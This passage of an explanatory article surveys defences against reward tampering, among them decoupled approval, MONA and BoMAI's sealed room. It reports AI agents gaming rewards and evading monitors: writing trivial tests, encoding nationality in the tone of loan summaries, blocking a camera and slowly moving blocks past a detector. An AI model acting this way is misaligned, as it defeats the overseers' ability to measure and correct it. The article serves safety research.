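The agent with secure rewards had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate was presumably accidental. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate, although the supervisor did not try to penalise tampering.

Most of the improvement came from training agents on approval of their own actions, before any decoupling. These agents tampered when they came across a block on their way to the apples, but did not go looking for one. Uesato and colleagues warn that this depends on the task, since another task might put opportunities to tamper directly in the agent's path.

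Relying on barriers alone is risky. The detector caught every case of tampering by a separate, already trained agent. But an agent that trained against the detector learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and tampered in 46% of episodes without the detector stopping it.

For most methods, the results are averages of only two training runs. The supervisor was a neural network that had learned from the true rewards, so it gave far better scores than a person could. A human supervisor would have to imagine the effects of actions the agent never took, which is harder than judging actions whose results she can see. Scoring enough actions would also take a lot of human time, because the agents trained for roughly 100 million steps.

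### Why feedback on each step is not enough

Many developers already give feedback on individual steps, for example by scoring each line of a mathematical argument as well as the answer. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) shows why this may not remove the incentive to tamper, even though the system has to follow a process that looks good.

In one experiment, a language model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A judge scores the tests for correctness but not coverage, and the program's score depends on how many of those tests it passes. Suppose thorough and trivial tests each earn 0.1, and the program then earns 0.6 with thorough tests and 1.0 with trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the choice of tests with the total reward from both steps, so it favors trivial tests, which earn 1.1 rather than 0.7. Scoring the tests separately doesn't prevent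 this, because the program's reward still counts toward the choice of tests.

MONA, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, stops that flow. Each step earns only

immediate reward + the overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later

In the example, both kinds of test earn 0.1, so the model gains nothing by writing trivial ones. The overseer doesn't have to recognise cheating, but the model can still learn long plans only if the overseer can see why each step is worthwhile.

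In the experiment, the model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning (a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash) learned to write the same trivial test ten times. When asked for a program to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order and wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

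In a second experiment, a model summarised each loan application and then decided from its own summary whether to accept. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded this by hiding the nationality in the summary's tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The monitor rarely detected this. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.

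### The blocked camera

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, is the closest to tampering with a sensor. An agent on a four-by-four grid can push two boxes, and the designers want one of them in a hole. A camera watches the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. It can therefore get more reward by first blocking the camera's view with one box and then pushing both into the hole. Even if this takes 20 extra steps, the agent loses 0.2 and gains 1 for the second box.

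With MONA, blocking the camera earns no immediate reward. It also earns no approval, because the overseer bases approval on how valuable each position is to an agent that puts in one box and stops.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from data that Farquhar and colleagues had released:

| Training | Cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
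| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with a learned overseer (Heath's best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from an agent that always cheated, and it learned to stop. This suggests that MONA changes which behavior is rewarded, rather than merely keeping the agent from discovering how to cheat.

The last row is Heath's own experiment. Ideal approval is available only in a toy world, so Heath trained two simple classifiers to estimate how likely an action was to be part of intended behaviour or of cheating, and used the difference as approval. The agent did not cheat, but this is weak evidence of safety because it failed at the task most of the time and so had little opportunity to cheat. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and most settings had only one run. With longer training, the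 agent might learn to do the task or to cheat.

### What MONA leaves open

The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues tested this by having a separate, fixed model make a decision from each summary and using the result as approval. The cheating returned because the summarising model learned to influence the fixed one through its tone. A developer who waits to see how an agent's work turns out before scoring each step could bring back the same incentive.

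MONA also leaves the agent with a reason to influence the score for its current step, for example by misleading the person who gives it. Suppose an agent can alter the firmware of its overseer's keyboard in one step. MONA removes the reason to do this if the change would raise only later scores, but not if it would also raise the score for that same step. Decoupled approval could help, because the score would usually go to an action other than the tampering.

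Step size therefore matters, and Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm within it. When they let the Camera Dropbox agent plan further ahead, it began to cheat. In versions where blocking the camera took two or three boxes, it could plan further ahead without cheating, but the developers of a real system won't know how many steps the easiest form of tampering takes.

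MONA may also lower performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who didn't understand the move would not have approved it, so a system trained with MONA would have been unlikely to learn it. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and suggested improving monitoring first. They expected MONA to become more useful as systems learned to do harmful things that monitors could not detect.

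### Sealing the operator in with the computer

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, combine a training rule with a physical barrier. Their theoretical agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator:

1. The door locks and an episode begins.
2. The agent prints text on a screen. The operator reads it and enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.
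3. If the operator asks to leave, the agent receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step, and the episode ends before the door opens.
4. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it.

The agent maximises only its reward for the current episode. While the door is shut, it can't affect anything outside, and by the time the door opens it has received all of that episode's reward. It therefore gains nothing from persuading the operator to do something for it outside.

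The design needs both an agent that cares only about the current episode and a room that leaks no information. If the agent cared about later episodes, it could use the operator to change the outside world in its favour. If the room leaked information, the agent could seek outside help during the episode.

The proposed room is a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum between the layers and a metal cage that blocks radio signals. The operator can see the screen but can't reach the computer, and enters text by interrupting laser beams. Cohen and colleagues think a large company could afford to build it. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory (2021)* keeps the same arrangement of operator, computer and door.

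The argument that the room is secure assumes physicists know all the ways information can travel. It also assumes that the operator can't start a nuclear reaction with his body and clothes, or control any particles he emits that pass through glass. The last two assumptions seem safe. The proof's assumption that nobody has tampered with the computer is more troublesome, because a chip altered at the factory would undermine the proof.

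The proof also makes assumptions about learning, because the agent has to discover how its rewards work. It might conclude that its reward is the number the operator enters, or the number stored in a certain part of the computer's memory. If nobody has ever changed that memory, both theories fit everything the agent has seen. But under the second theory, the agent could gain by tricking the operator into starting something outside that would later alter the memory.

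To discourage such theories, Cohen and colleagues make the agent favour models of the world that need little memory during an episode. A model that uses ℓ units of memory starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. If β is one half, ten extra units make a model about a thousand times less credible at the start. The proof then needs two assumptions:

- The agent's collection of possible models includes a correct one.
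- Any sufficiently accurate model in which the agent's actions affect its rewards through the outside world needs more memory than the correct model.

Given these assumptions, the probability that the agent eventually stops using the dangerous models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The evidence for the second assumption is thin. Cohen and colleagues found that successful programs for larger simulated tasks tended to use more memory, but they present this only as a sign that researchers could test the assumption.

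The guarantee sets no limit on how long "eventually" takes. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn early on that opening the door ends its rewards, before it knew enough to make elaborate plans. Nobody could run BoMAI as specified, because it would have to simulate the whole world alongside many alternatives.

The room doesn't protect the operator's judgement either. The agent earns reward for any answer that convinces him, whether or not it is correct. It might also threaten him. Cohen and colleagues consider threats unlikely to work, because the agent could affect the world outside the room only through the operator, who could choose to do nothing after leaving.

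Developers can't seal thousands of labellers into such rooms. They could still adopt part of the idea by finalizing the score for a piece of work before any of the work takes effect outside the test environment.

### Incentives or hardware?

The two approaches protect against different problems:

| Source of the problem | Training that removes the incentive | Secure hardware and independent records |
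|---|---|---|
| An AI system tampers to earn reward | Removes the reason, if the design's assumptions hold | Work until the system finds a way around them |
| An AI system tampers for another reason | Little or no effect | Work until the system finds a way around them |
| An outsider, administrator or supplier tampers | No effect | Can prevent or reveal it |
| A device develops a fault | No effect | Can reveal it |
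| An answer misleads an honest labeller | Little effect, since a misleading answer can still earn approval | No effect |

The second row matters because removing a reward for tampering doesn't control every goal a system learns. Everitt and colleagues analyze only the goals that training encourages, not whether the trained system will pursue them. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model might cheat because of a "character" its developers gave it, even if reinforcement learning did not encourage cheating.

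Everitt and colleagues argue most strongly for changing incentives, and they doubt that barriers will hold against a sufficiently capable agent. A system with no reason to tamper stays safe in this respect as it becomes more capable. Uesato and colleagues share this aim but would add detectors. A penalty would discourage the tampering that the detectors catch, and the training design would avoid rewarding the rest.

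The case for secure hardware is strongest when the adversary is a person, because developers can't retrain a thief or a dishonest administrator. Secure hardware also protects incentive designs such as MONA, which anyone able to alter the training software could switch off.

For most developers in 2026, securing the channel seems the better place to start. Independent records and confirmation devices work with any training method and don't make the AI system less capable. The incentive designs have succeeded mainly in small simulated worlds, often with an ideal judge. But a developer who trains a system against a detector should expect the system to learn to evade it, as the REALab agent did, and in that case the evidence favors the incentive designs.

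A direct comparison would help to settle how much developers should rely on incentives and how much on hardware. Researchers could train one copy of a capable model in the ordinary way and another with MONA or decoupled approval, using human judges, and then give both a chance to alter a feedback device in an isolated test system. If the second copy left the device alone and performed nearly as well on ordinary tasks, developers would have good reason to rely more on incentives. If it tampered as often as the first, or became much less useful, they would have to depend on the hardware.
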